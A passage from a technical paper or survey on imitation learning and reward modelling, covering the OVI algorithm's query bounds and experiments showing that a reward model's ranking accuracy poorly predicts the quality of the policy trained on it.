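Interaction with the expert helps when the value class is right. The OVI algorithm learns the policy in order from the first step to the last. At each step, it runs the policy it has learned for the earlier steps and asks the expert what to do in the states it reaches. It then plays a two-player game to learn the policy for the current step. One player picks the value function under which the expert's actions beat the learner's by the most, and the other shifts the policy towards actions with high values. The number of expert queries grows with the logarithm of the size of the value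 class and does not depend on the number of states. In the basic version, it also grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$. The guarantee also covers suboptimal experts.

In experiments on four standard control tasks, the expert was a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units, and the learners' layers had between 2 and 64 units. Methods that copy the expert's actions did well at 64 units but got worse as the learner's network shrank, while OVI still performed well with 2 units per layer. Viano and colleagues leave the case of a wrong value class to future work, so they do not give a rate for the loss.

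### Measurements of reward error and policy performance

Experiments on language models often report a reward model's accuracy, which is the share of comparisons it ranks correctly. Accuracy does not measure the size of the mistakes, and it depends on which pairs the test contains. In the three-response example, the maximum-likelihood reward correctly ranks 99.6% of the pairs of different responses that the reference policy generates, yet it leads to a gap of 0.48. The nearest reward ranks 0.4% of them correctly and leads to a gap of 0.024.

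Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a similar mismatch in story writing. They trained language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to judge which of two stories is better. Some judges output only a verdict, while others generated reasoning first. They then used the judges' comparisons to train policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters by online DPO. A separate judge with 32 billion parameters stood in for the true reward, both labeling the smaller judges' training data and rating the policies' stories.

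The judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate at every size, but those that gave only a verdict produced better policies in seven of eight matched comparisons. With judge and policy both at 4 billion parameters, the policy's best Elo rating was 961 with the verdict-only judge and 803 with the reasoning judge. On the usual Elo scale, the policy rated 961 would win about 71% of comparisons with the other. With further training, the reasoning judge's policy fell to 501, below the 542 of a policy whose reasoning judge had no special training, even though the specially trained judge was more accurate (83.2% against 60.0%).

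Capacity did matter. Larger verdict-only judges produced better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy.

Two other papers also find that a reward model's accuracy is an unreliable guide to policy performance. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench2 correlated negatively with the improvement in true reward after training. The experiments in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) suggest one reason, which is that training is slow when a reward model gives nearly the same score to all the responses a policy currently produces, however accurately it ranks them. Within a fixed training budget, a less accurate reward model with more varied scores can produce a better policy, in some cases better than the one produced by training on the true reward. This is an optimisation error, which the bounds in the earlier sections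 exclude by assuming that the policy is optimal for the learned reward.

None of these experiments isolates realizability error. Raychev and colleagues come closest by varying the judge's size while using the same labelled story pairs, about 21,800 in total. But a larger judge may also learn more from limited data and be easier to train, so all three kinds of error can change at once. Their results also do not support a square-root relationship over a linear one, because accuracy is not one of the error measures in the bounds and Elo ratings are not in units of reward.

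A cleaner experiment would use a known true reward and, for each reward class, add comparisons until the error stopped falling. It would then train each policy to convergence and plot the gap against the remaining error on log-log axes. The slope would give the exponent of the error. As shown earlier, this exponent can be 1 for the reward error and 1/2 for the value realizability error with the same policies.
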